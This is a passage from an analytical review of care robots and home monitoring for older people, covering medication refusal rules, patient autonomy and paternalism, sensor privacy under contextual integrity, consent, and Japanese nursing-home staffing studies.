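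Others who preferred full automation found it convenient. Even so, several wanted to keep control of some decisions, such as what to do about a possible wrong medicine or a change of dose. Those who preferred confirmation worried mostly about automatic recording and where their data went.

Undo may be the hardest control for someone with poor memory to use. If she takes a tablet out of the box but does not swallow it, and the system records the tablet as taken, she has to notice the entry and remember what she did. Spoken feedback would help. One interviewee who liked full automation was uneasy because the system did not clearly repeat what it had recorded.

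The experiment is reasonable evidence that people want some way to correct an automated record. It is weaker evidence about older people, because the main sample also included other people with an interest in care or digital health. Participants also used the prototype in a single session, with no real medicine. Most importantly, the undo button reversed an entry in a log. Swallowing the wrong tablet can't be undone, so a dispenser needs a check before the user takes it.

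### When someone refuses a medicine

A robot that offers medicine needs a rule for what to do when the user refuses. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the SLEEC method to this case. It uses a decision ladder, a diagram based on Jens Rasmussen's research into how people process information and act on it.

The left side of the ladder leads up from the first signal to a diagnosis. A timer goes off, the robot tells the user that her medicine is due, she refuses, and the robot checks how important the medicine is. At the top, someone compares the likely consequences of respecting her refusal with those of preventing harm, and chooses between them. The right side leads down from that choice to the robot's actions.

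People make the choice at the top of the ladder in advance, as with the curtain rule, so the robot handles only the lower parts. Townsend and colleagues suggest that people should make this choice as if behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. A nurse who might turn out to be the patient would perhaps be slower to approve a rule that overrides refusals.

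The resulting rules depend on whether the medicine is critical to the user's health and how urgently she needs it. The paper gives each rule in English and in the SLEEC rule language, but the two versions differ.

| Medicine refused | Rule in English | Rule in the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma inhaler, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
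| Antibiotic, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Antibiotic, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support at any time within 2 hours |
| Vitamin | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Vitamin, once the count reaches 10 | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

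A robot programmed from the formal rules would therefore give a user a medium-urgency antibiotic about two hours earlier than the English rule allows. It could also give her the vitamin despite her refusal, because the formal rule requires the robot to count the refusal but does not forbid it from giving the tablet.

More seriously, the formal rules treat giving a critical medicine and calling support as one action. The robot therefore cannot call a nurse without also giving the medicine to someone who has just refused it, which could mean holding the person's head if the medicine comes in an inhaler.

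The rules also contain no condition about mental capacity, although an adult with capacity may refuse even life-saving medicine. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a real case might require assessing the user's emotional or cognitive state.

Separating the decision to call someone from the decision to override a refusal would solve much of this. Urgency would determine how quickly the robot calls a person, and the patient's mental capacity would determine whether that person may override her refusal. If she refuses a vitamin, the robot puts the bottle away. If she refuses an antibiotic, it asks why, offers the tablet again later and tells a nurse while there is still time to act. If she refuses her inhaler during an asthma attack, it calls someone at once, stays with her and keeps the inhaler within reach.

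Asking why someone refuses is important because the answer may give the robot information it lacks. Someone who refuses her insulin may already have had it or may not have eaten, and a dose could then be dangerous. Someone who refuses a large tablet may find it painful to swallow. None of the published rules requires the robot to ask.

Classing medicines by type can also mislead. AZoRobotics, a trade news site, reports that the Andersons' Nao robot would back off if a patient refused a medicine that carries little risk when missed, such as a painkiller. That is sensible for a mild headache, but missing a painkiller could be serious for a woman with a healing hip.

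Townsend and colleagues have not yet consulted anyone about what should happen at the top of the ladder. They list patients among those who could help set the priorities, but later describe the stakeholders as doctors, nurses and carers. Patients should be included, since they know most about why people refuse medicines.

### How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied how people react when a nurse overrides a patient's refusal. They ran a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. In their stories, a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force.

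Participants found it more acceptable for a nurse, human or robot, to respect the patient's refusal than to carry out the order. They also found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. These results held regardless of how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the robot's supervision was fully automated.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles such as personal autonomy. However, the robot that disobeys the doctor in their stories is also doing what the patient wants. The results do not support letting a robot disobey the patient, and may only mean that people think a patient's refusal should outrank a doctor's order.

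The University of Helsinki's press release *Can robots have morals?* says that people accept human nurses who overrule a patient's autonomy. This overstates the finding, because participants preferred both human and robot nurses to respect the patient's refusal. The release also suggests that patients will accept medical AI's decisions as readily as a human's only if the AI shows sensitivity and empathy. That is plausible, but the finding that competence made little difference does not show that empathy would make more.

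The experiments are fairly strong evidence of a general reluctance to let robots use force, since the result held across several versions of the story. They provide less evidence about care, because readers of a short story have no duty to the patient and do not face the consequences of a missed dose.

### Refusing therapy and walking back alone

Most refusals in a care home are less dramatic. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy and accompany them there. Five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders took part. In interviews, they described what mattered to them at each stage and chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards. The study also included two focus groups.

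All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse therapy, and that her autonomy then takes priority over care, the wish of others to promote her well-being. Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. One relative thought that it "should motivate but not decide".

Motivating a resident can easily turn into pressuring her. A therapist in the study said that staff always try "at least twice", and that knowing when to stop depends on reading the resident. The therapist doubted that a robot could read residents this subtly. A robot can also keep asking indefinitely, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts, perhaps one that the resident sets herself.

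Residents and caregivers disagreed about residents who want to walk back from therapy alone. One resident did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. Caregivers worried about falls and about having to search for residents who got lost. One caregiver argued that some residents cannot assess the danger, and that "in this case, safety comes first."

Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can intervene if necessary. This is better than blocking her path, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because if a caregiver comes every time, the resident never walks back alone. The notification would be more useful if staff had agreed with her beforehand when they would come, for instance if she had not reached her room after ten minutes.

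Participants mentioned safety much more often than autonomy, but this does not mean they ranked it higher. Safety came up at every stage of the journey, while autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused. A designer who weighted each value by how often people mentioned it would handle refusals wrongly.

The study included only five residents from one home, and nobody tested the proposed solution. But its main result resembles that of Draper and Sorell's earlier focus groups in several countries, where people generally put autonomy first except when safety was at risk. That exception needs a limit, because always putting safety first would keep frail people in their chairs.

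### Who controls the switch

Older people and carers also differ, though sometimes only slightly, over who should be in charge of the robot. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) introduced a TIAGo robot to 48 older adults attending day care and 53 professional caregivers. Both groups then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

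| Statement | Older adults | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| She should be able to choose its functions and disable others | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| She should be able to switch it off, for example when friends visit | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| It should switch itself back on after a set period | 4.6 | 4.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but both groups agreed with every statement. The caregivers included students, and the groups met the robot separately, so the figures may not reflect what happens when a resident and an experienced nurse disagree about the same robot.

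The last two statements can conflict. If a woman switches off the robot because a friend has come to tell her something private, she will not want it to start again halfway through the conversation. Automatic reactivation was meant for people who might forget that the robot was off. Asking her how long it should stay off would deal with both concerns, as long as she can also choose "until I say so".

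Carers in an earlier study had stronger doubts. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a Service Robot Which Supports Independent Living of Older People Disobey*, used a scenario about a robot that coaches an older person to regain lost abilities. Tobis and colleagues report that informal and professional carers were divided over whether older people should be in charge of the robot, mainly because of concerns about security. Such a robot may have a reason to disobey, since a user who has everything fetched for her may lose the strength to fetch it herself. But if she agreed to be coached, she should also be able to end the coaching.

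Ownership can affect people's views too. Robohub, a robotics news site, published an online poll with 325 responses. In one case, a man called Jack has had a stroke and orders his care robot to bring him junk food, against his doctor's advice to eat healthily. Whether respondents thought the robot should obey depended significantly on who owned it. This is awkward for care homes, which usually own their equipment. Jack's right to eat unhealthy food does not depend on who bought the robot, although a home might reasonably decide not to send its robots on shopping errands.

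*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Participants expected such robots to give patients more autonomy but also wanted human oversight. These aims can conflict. For example, a man whose robot helps him walk to the garden gains little independence if a nurse has to approve every walk.

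### Paternalism and changing mental capacity

Paternalism means interfering with someone's freedom purely for that person's own good. Hiding a woman's walking frame so that she stays in her chair is paternalism, but moving it to keep a fire exit clear is not, because that protects other people.

Ethicists have not settled what limits to place on a robot's actions. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications found in early 2023. It lists barriers to autonomous and informed decisions among the hazards for older people, and conflicts between stakeholder groups among the open questions. The review collects arguments but does not assess which are stronger.

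*Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) argues that assistive robots should never act paternalistically towards competent older adults. Its example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a home robot for people who live independently. If a user salts her food against medical advice, the robot may remind her of the advice but must not take away the salt.

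Liedo argues partly that competent adults are entitled to make such choices, and that prejudice about age leads others to doubt older people's competence. Liedo also draws on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that paternalism is acceptable only within a certain kind of personal relationship. For example, a parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger probably may not. Ho concludes that a robot cannot have such a relationship with its user.

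Emergencies are a problem for Ho's argument, since a stranger may surely pull someone out of the path of a bus. A defender could reply that the pedestrian would almost certainly agree and there is no time to ask. That reply would allow a robot to steady someone who is about to fall, but not to keep her indoors all afternoon.

Liedo does, however, allow a robot to take part in a paternalistic act if people have decided on it and can justify it. For example, if a nurse decides to keep the salt in a locked cupboard, the robot can follow that decision, and the nurse is responsible for it. But participants in Laakasuo and colleagues' experiments judged a robot more harshly than a human even when both were following a doctor's order, so they apparently did not see the robot as merely carrying out the doctor's decision.

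Liedo bases this position on relational autonomy, the view that people develop and exercise the ability to run their own lives through their relationships. On this view, some interference can support autonomy. A woman who always talks over medical decisions with her sister is no less autonomous for it, and a robot could help by offering to ring the sister. But relatives can also push someone into a decision, and a robot would have trouble distinguishing advice from pressure.

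A third position gives more weight to protection when someone has dementia. In the Swiss study, the caregiver who put safety first was thinking of residents who cannot assess a danger. The law also lets carers act in the best interests of a person who lacks the mental capacity to make a particular decision. Liedo discusses such people only briefly, saying that someone who is no longer capable is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot.

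All three positions are harder to apply when a person's mental capacity changes during the day. Suppose a woman has Lewy body dementia, which can make someone alert in the morning and very confused by evening. She is taking antibiotics for a chest infection. At 10 a.m., she refuses a tablet because the last one made her sick, and she wants to speak to the doctor. At 7 p.m., she refuses because she thinks the tablets are poison.

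| Position | Morning refusal | Evening refusal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never paternalistic towards competent adults | Accept it and help her reach the doctor | She may no longer count as a suitable user | Somebody has to notice when she becomes confused |
| Relational autonomy | Accept it and offer to ring her sister | Involve her sister and a nurse | The sister and the nurse may disagree |
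| Protection in dementia | Accept it if she has capacity | A nurse may decide in her best interests | Staff may start to treat her as incapable in the morning too |

Taken literally, Liedo's answer would mean withdrawing the robot every evening, when she probably needs the most help. It would be more workable to keep the robot but stop relying on it to settle refusals once she seems confused. No sensor can reliably detect when she becomes confused, so the robot would need to call a nurse whenever it was unsure.

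When she refused the antibiotic in the morning, she complained of feeling sick. That complaint is still the best evidence of what she wants in the evening, but the nurse on the late shift may not have heard it. If the robot passes it on with her permission, the nurse can ask the doctor for a different antibiotic instead of arguing with her about poison. A robot that recorded only "refused, 10:00" and "refused, 19:00" would leave out her complaint, which is the most useful information.

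The infection may be making her confusion worse, so treating it could help her decide for herself again. Liedo accepts that interfering with a person's choice can sometimes increase their later autonomy, as when parents make a reluctant child learn to read. This gives the nurse, but not the robot, a reason to try harder to persuade her to accept treatment than to take a vitamin, because the robot cannot judge whether her confusion will pass.

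She could also plan for the evenings on a morning when she is thinking clearly. For example, she might tell the robot that if she refuses a tablet, it should offer it once more and then fetch the nurse rather than argue. This would respect her judgement when it is at its best, but one evening she may tell the robot to leave her alone, which the plan does not cover.

In that case, the robot can leave the room and still call the nurse. Liedo thinks a user should always be able to send the robot away, and there is little reason to remove that power when she becomes confused. She may be unable to weigh the risks of an untreated infection, but she can still know that she does not want the robot beside her bed.

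## Monitoring at home: what is recorded and who is told

An older woman can tell a robot to leave her bedroom but can't do the same with a sensor on the door frame, which she may have forgotten is there. A home monitor helps her mainly by passing information about her to somebody else, so who receives it, and when, matters at least as much as the choice of sensor.

### From sensor to visit

Most home monitors work in four stages. A sensor records something simple, such as a door opening. Software compares the record with a fixed limit or the person's usual pattern. If the difference is large enough, the software sends an alert, and then somebody has to phone or visit.

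Shanghai's Putuo district uses water meters to detect when an elderly resident may need help. *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, explains that an alarm goes off when a resident uses less than 0.01 cubic metres of water in a day (ten litres, or roughly two toilet flushes). A call centre then rings the resident and, if nobody answers, asks relatives and the neighbourhood committee to check. A leaking cistern could keep the reading above ten litres while the resident lay on the floor, and a weekend away would set off a false alarm.

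| Sensor | What it records | What others can infer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door sensor | Each opening and closing, with the time | Late nights, hospital stays, regular visitors | A fall indoors, until the time limit runs out |
| Radar | Position, movement and sometimes breathing | Falls, restless nights, long stays in the bathroom | Why someone is lying still |
| Microphone | Speech and other sounds | Pain, quarrels, money worries, who visits | A quiet fall |
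| Camera | Images, sometimes with sound | Almost anything in view, including undress | Whatever happens out of view |

The city of Hefei uses door sensors that send one alert after 24 hours without movement and a more urgent one after 48. These sensors are a reasonable way to prevent someone from lying dead at home for a week, but they are poor fall detectors. A woman who falls just after fetching her newspaper could lie on the floor for almost a day before anyone is alerted.

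Radar is much faster. In Nanjing, community workers reached a resident within minutes of a fall in the toilet, according to CCTV News. The radar stores no images, so installers can put it in rooms where few people would accept a camera. But its records can still be intimate, such as how long someone spends in the toilet each night.

The sound a device's microphone picks up can differ from what the device stores and what it sends. Sensi, which makes an audio monitor for home care, describes the system in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as "triggered only upon detecting anomalies". But the system has to process ordinary sound to detect an anomaly, and a Sensi press release refers to "24/7 audio AI technology". The journalist Steven Blum, who had pushed for a Sensi device in his father's home, later asked for the transcripts. In *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (2026),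 he describes reading his father's personal conversations and feeling "like a spy". Sensi has said that nobody has access to the raw audio, but a transcript of a private conversation is nearly as revealing.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum proposed that a breach of privacy is a flow of information that violates the norms of its setting. Her theory is an alternative to thinking of privacy as secrecy or as control over information about oneself, as people often do. It can explain why a woman might readily tell her nurse about a bladder problem but be mortified if the nurse told her son-in-law, which secrecy does not explain.

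In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by the people involved (the person it is about, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principle". This principle is the condition under which the information is passed on, such as in confidence, as the law requires, or in return for similar information. Control by the person concerned is only one such condition, so a signed consent form doesn't make every flow appropriate, and a nurse who tells a paramedic about a patient's allergy without asking the patient has done nothing wrong.

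New technology often creates flows that break an old norm or that no norm covers. Nissenbaum does not regard this as bad in itself, and suggests comparing the new flow with the old one in three steps:

1. Ask who gains and who loses, including any shift in power.
2. Ask whether the result is fair and respects values such as autonomy.
3. Ask whether the flow serves the purposes of its setting. For health care, these include curing disease and relieving pain.

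### One missed meal, four recipients

Suppose a monitor reports at half past one that a woman who lives alone has missed lunch. The monitor has recorded only that nothing moved in her kitchen. She may be fasting, or she may have eaten a sandwich in her armchair. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) raises the difficulty that raw signals from devices such as motion detectors seem to have no meaning, and so fall outside the norms of contextual integrity. Families have views about who should know that their mother isn't eating, but hardly any about who should know that a kitchen sensor detected no movement. The norms begin to apply when software labels the lack of movement, perhaps wrongly, as a missed meal.

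If an elderly woman is eating little, her daughter might well expect to hear about it, and might bring soup. But normally the mother would tell her, choosing the moment and giving the reason, and would hear the daughter's news in return. A sensor sends information only one way, and if it reports every meal, it lets the daughter supervise her mother. Other uses are gentler. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* describes a man who likes to talk on the phone in his den. Before calling, his niece checks the sensor data to see if he is in his chair, which he finds convenient.

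A nurse has a good reason to know about the meal if the woman has just taken insulin. Nurses usually receive such information in confidence, so the nurse should not mention the meal to the daughter without the woman's permission. If the woman is well and eats when she likes, a nurse has little more reason to know about the meal than a neighbour does.

An insurer could respond to the same information by paying for meal deliveries or, where the law allows, by charging her more. Home data may be valuable to insurers, since a software executive quoted in AARP's *AI and caregiving crisis* says it can predict when someone is about to need hospital care. Nissenbaum's third step gives a reason for caution even if the woman has ticked a consent box. She argues that when too many people can see medical records, some patients avoid diagnosis, which defeats the purpose of health care. Similarly, a woman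 who knows that her insurer counts her meals may run the microwave at noon just so the sensor records one, which would mislead the nurse as well as the insurer.

The manufacturer often receives the data first because its servers process it. It needs some of the data to find faulty sensors, but it is much less clear what it may do with the rest. According to its press release, Sensi analyses hundreds of millions of anonymised data points from older people receiving home care. This may improve the product for everyone, but few of those people are likely to have formed a view about it. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that where no norm governs a flow of data, there may be no settled answer about whether it is appropriate.

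That is a serious limitation in a private home, which has fewer explicit rules than a hospital or a court. Researchers can look for unwritten norms with surveys. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) did so by generating many possible information flows from combinations of the theory's parameters. But an average answer is a poor guide to one family, because some daughters ring every evening and others would consider that prying. The theory is more useful for writing the settings, because it requires a recipient and a condition for each type of information, which a single "share my data" switch does not specify.

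### A dialogue about what to share

Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino (2023) tried to give older adults some of this control in *Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns*. They began with a focus group of four people who had cared for parents or grandparents. One said of the older person, "this isn't a pet that you are just trying to keep alive," and the group wanted fewer cameras and more respect for independence.

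The researchers then built a prototype that uses motion sensors to recognise activities such as sleeping, eating and going to the toilet. When it detects an unusual pattern, it alerts a carer and can explain what was unusual. If the carer asks for more information, the system waits until the older person seems to be resting, passes on the question and lets the person decide what to answer.

Five older adults and five professional carers from a day-care centre gave their opinions in video interviews of about an hour. They watched a recording of the system responding to frequent toilet visits, a possible sign of a urinary infection, but did not use the system themselves. The older adults were in their sixties and seventies. All of them lived with a partner or family because the researchers could not recruit anyone who lived alone.

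Both groups liked the idea. The carers doubted whether older people would manage the technology, while all five older adults were willing to try. One valued being able to decide what further information to share. Another worried about what would happen if someone in an emergency could not answer.

However, the older person controls only what is shared after the first alert. That alert goes to the carer automatically, so the carer already knows how often the older person has been to the toilet before the system asks her anything. If she then declines to answer, her silence may worry the carer more than an answer would. When the facts are embarrassing, it seems better to ask her before alerting the carer. One family carer, for example, described a father who had carried a urine bag around for months.

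For toilet visits and meals, the system could ask the woman it monitors before telling anyone: "You've been up a lot tonight. Shall I let the nurse know?" For a suspected fall, it could still alert someone at once. But a confused woman might say no every night while an infection got worse. She and the nurse could agree beforehand that the system will tell the nurse after two such nights, whatever she answers.

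The carer may also receive many alerts that mean very little. The software labels an activity abnormal if its length, frequency or starting time falls outside a 90% range based on past data. Even if the range fits well, about one ordinary value in ten will fall outside it. For someone who eats three meals a day, starting times alone would produce about two false alerts a week. The prototype's 89% accuracy at detecting anomalies apparently measures how well it reproduces these labels, not how often anyone needed help. The data came from one 57-year-old man over 21 days.

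Lee and colleagues rightly present the interviews as early feedback. A few people found the idea attractive, but the interviews give no evidence of how they would feel after a month of questions.

### The programme in Hefei

Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a government-funded programme in the Luyang district of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. The programme has put devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them aged 80 or above. An alert sets off a three-tier response involving relatives, community workers and community officials.

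The district handles around a dozen alerts a day from 600 homes, or about seven per home each year. That seems manageable for each family. CCTV News reports that Hefei as a whole now monitors more than 13,100 older people. At the same rate, the city would handle about 260 alerts a day.

One alert came on 15 June 2026, when a resident's door had not moved for more than 48 hours. Community workers rang several times, went to her home and then learned from relatives that she was in hospital with a lung complaint. Before the sensors, the city had a "curtain pact", which relied on community workers seeing residents' windows from outside and did not work for people on high floors. A resident presumably knew when she had opened her curtains, but a door sensor sends its signal without any deliberate act by her.

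The account of Luyang comes from local officials through Xinhua, China's state news agency. One official told Xinhua that human inspections alone could hardly identify such risks, which is plausible, but a dozen alerts a day measures only workload. Neither state outlet reports how many of the alerts were emergencies, how quickly anyone arrived or how many emergencies the sensors missed. No independent evaluation appears to have been published.

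A smaller scheme in Hong Kong gives some idea of what such alerts usually mean. TVB News' *Sensor devices help the old living alone* (2026) reports that it covers 104 households on one public housing estate, usually with a 48-hour limit. The sensors had produced 226 alerts by the end of June 2026, according to The Standard's *Smart door sensors offer safety net against lonely deaths*. Volunteers followed up every alert and found all the residents safe. Most were in hospital or had travelled without telling anyone. These figures also come from the organisers, and the alert rate cannot be calculated from them without a launch date.

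In Putuo, the water meters produced 953 alerts in a month, again mainly because of travel, stays with children and urgent hospital admissions. A rare discovery may justify many unnecessary visits, but the schemes mostly reveal where people are. A Hong Kong councillor said that the door sensors do not track residents' movements or record personal information. Even so, they lead volunteers to find out who is in hospital and who has gone to the mainland, sometimes by asking the neighbours.

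### When someone else agrees

CCTV News also describes a 78-year-old man in Xiamen who has had difficulty walking since he caught polio as a child. In May 2026, after a community survey and with his family's agreement, installers put sensors in his living room and beside his bed. The report mentions no cognitive impairment, and it does not say whether he himself agreed. His wife lives there too, so the sensors also monitor her.

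A relative's agreement is easy to obtain because the relative is often the person who wants the monitor, but it does not replace the consent of an older person who can give it. If the older person can't consent, relatives who want reassurance should not be the only people to judge what he or she would have wanted.

Suspected abuse is the strongest reason for covert monitoring. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) notes that about half of nursing-home residents have Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and that researchers believe abuse among people with these conditions is significantly underreported. Some families use cameras known as "granny cams", and telling a suspected abuser about one would defeat its purpose. But a hidden camera in a bedroom also films the resident changing clothes, and the people watching are often relatives the resident would never have undressed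 in front of. A specific suspicion might justify a week of hidden recording, reviewed by an independent person, but it would not justify leaving the camera there for years.

Ordinary monitors can also become covert by accident. *Technological Solutions for Social Isolation Monitoring of the Elderly*, a survey of such systems, recommends small wireless sensors in places where people soon stop noticing them. AARP describes a radar monitor that looks like an audio speaker. Residents may welcome this because it keeps their home from looking like a clinic. But a visitor has no way to know that the device is recording, and a resident with memory loss may not know either.

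Visitors rarely get a choice about being recorded. In the United States, audio and video recordings typically require the consent of the person recorded, according to KFF Health News, but the law is unclear about activity data from sensors. A door sensor can record that someone arrived at nine in the evening and left at seven the next morning. Liedo cites a recommendation that a robot should turn away when it detects signs of a private conversation. A system with a fixed microphone could pause recording instead, but it would have to analyse the conversation to recognise it as private.

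Care workers are in a weaker position than visitors because they can't simply leave. ISRAEL21c's *An AI monitor that aims to take care of our elderly relatives* explains that Sensi's system lets supervisors monitor the care their staff provide. A recording can clear a carer who is falsely accused, but being recorded can also discourage her from chatting about her own life, which for some clients is the best part of the visit.

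Consent to monitoring also has to be ongoing. IEEE's *How the agetech industry is navigating consent and autonomy* notes that a person with early dementia may agree to monitoring one day and forget what she approved by the next. A form she signed in March is weak evidence of what she wants in October. Someone could ask her again every month, and whenever the system adds a sensor or shares her data with someone new. If she is startled each time she notices the device, her carers should take that seriously, even if she agrees each time they explain it.

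She could also state in advance what she would accept if her memory got much worse. But people may find it hard to imagine themselves in that state. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, an interview study, older people thought video surveillance was acceptable only for those with advanced cognitive decline, and never pictured themselves in that condition. An advance choice is still better than none, but she may be choosing for a condition she does not expect to have.

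### What older people accept

Many older people accept monitoring, particularly without cameras. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* surveyed 112 adults aged 50 and over between 2018 and 2022. The more they felt they needed home sensors, the more comfortable they were with them. In *Elderly Perception on the Internet of Things-Based Integrated Smart-Home System*, most older participants cared much less about privacy than about other factors. One participant wanted neighbours, friends or family to have the information because they could help. People who dislike monitoring are probably less likely to join such studies, so the results may overstate acceptance.

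In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 80 older adults who had tried a voice assistant for three days to rate their comfort with different uses of their data from 1 to 7. Participants were most comfortable with the assistant using the data (5.50), followed by clinicians receiving it (5.28) and care partners, such as relatives, receiving it (5.05).

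These differences are small and may not reflect the recipient alone. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, when they knew the assistant better. The purposes also differed, since the assistant would use the data to personalise its support. "The assistant" also involves more than one recipient, because it ran on Microsoft's servers with a model from OpenAI. Participants might have scored "two technology companies" differently.

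The type of information mattered more. Comfort averaged 5.89 for demographic details, 4.90 for voice recordings and 4.59 for the memories people shared in reminiscence sessions. The participants were fairly used to technology and had few problems with everyday thinking, so the results may not apply to people with dementia. Viranda and colleagues recommend asking people for separate permission for each use and letting them change their choices later. A woman could then let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of summaries for her daughter.

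There is much less evidence about whether people can switch monitoring off in practice. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found too few options for control, and one of their interviewees wanted to opt out of monitoring in some situations. But their study did not test an off switch, and they note that it is not known how well the software would work if an older adult asked for a gap in the data.

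A gap in the sensor data is a particular problem for systems that treat inactivity as a warning. If a woman unplugs her door sensor for the weekend, the software may register a collapse and send someone to check. The Hong Kong organisers encourage residents to report their travel plans in advance, which reduces false alarms but means telling volunteers about every trip. A pause button could instead send the message "paused until Monday" without giving a reason, but she and her family would have to accept that nobody would come if she fell on Saturday.

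## What trials and deployments have found

Officials in Hefei can say how many alerts their monitoring programme handles in a day, but not how many residents are better off because of it. Studies of other assistive systems usually do measure effects, most often on mood, loneliness or staff numbers. Very few measure whether a system respected the norms its users cared about. Mood scores do not show this, because a robot can cheer someone up while ignoring what she tells it.

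Older people have social norms in mind when they consider care robots. In September 2026, Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 people aged 65 or over about robots and similar technology. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 41.3% worried that the technology would be hard to use, 31.7% that a robot would touch their body, and 29.8% that fewer people would come to see them. A trial that measured only mood could miss all three concerns.

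### Staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots since 2015. Its official definition of a robot includes sensors that alert staff when a resident has got out of bed, as well as machines that lift people. In a 2017 national survey of nursing homes, 26% of the 857 homes analysed had some kind of robot, most often a monitoring system.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used this survey to estimate how robots affect staffing. They relied on differences in robot subsidies between Japan's prefectures, because comparing homes with and without robots could mislead if well-run homes both buy robots and find it easier to hire. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others few or none, for reasons that seemed to have little to do with staffing. If homes in prefectures that planned more subsidies had more robots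 and more staff, the robots probably explain the extra staff, provided the subsidies did not affect staffing in some other way.

One study estimated that having robots led care homes to employ 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the growth was among non-regular employees, who have flexible and often part-time contracts with fewer benefits. A Stanford University fund and a Japanese public research grant paid for the study.

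The estimates look too large to take literally. The average home employed 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people. Yet a typical subsidy covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, and prefectures planned to subsidise an average of one robot for every five homes. A few bed sensors seem unlikely to lead a home to employ 12 more care workers.

The simple comparison gave a difference of only 3% to 8%. Eggleston and colleagues suggest this understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is possible, but generous prefectures may also have differed in ways the researchers' checks did not detect. The survey also counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones would appear to have increased its staffing.

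The 2017 survey did not measure how residents fared, and the paper treats the higher number of nurses per resident only as a hint of better care. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) goes further, presenting the study as evidence that robots need not lower the quality of care.

### Restraints, bed sores and falls

A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), did ask about residents. It surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, which let the researchers follow changes within each home. I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee* reports that 265 homes answered both surveys. Stanford, the University of Notre Dame and Japanese public research grants funded the work.

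The link with staffing was much weaker this time. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and that doubling this number was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses. Homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots, also reported fewer bed sores and less use of physical restraints. Homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move around on their own, reported more falls.

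*Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), published by the American think tank ITIF, associates robot adoption with 26% fewer bed sores, 7% fewer falls at night and 3% fewer full-time care workers. These are correlations, and robots may not have caused the improvements. A manager who decides to stop tying residents to their beds may buy sensors as part of the same plan, in which case the decision would explain much of the improvement. The surveys also cover the first two years of the pandemic, when much else changed in nursing homes.

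The finding on restraint still matters because it directly concerns a norm. A sensor could plausibly reduce the use of restraints. If staff strap a woman into bed because nobody can watch her at night, an alert when she sits up gives them a safer way to let her move.

What the homes counted as restraint matters, though. A home could remove a resident's straps and then send a carer to put her back to bed every time the sensor goes off. Its recorded use of restraint would fall to zero, although she would be no freer to get up. Stephen and colleagues found that some patients and relatives regard such alarms as restraint in themselves. To find out whether residents gained any freedom, a survey would have to record what staff did after each alert.

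The increase in falls with mobility robots is just as hard to judge. It may mean that the robots were unsafe, or that residents who used to sit all day had started walking. Draper and Sorell's example of someone who would rather be bruised than stay seated shows why more falls are not always a worse result. The surveys did not record whether residents thought the risk was worthwhile.

### A home that gave its robots back

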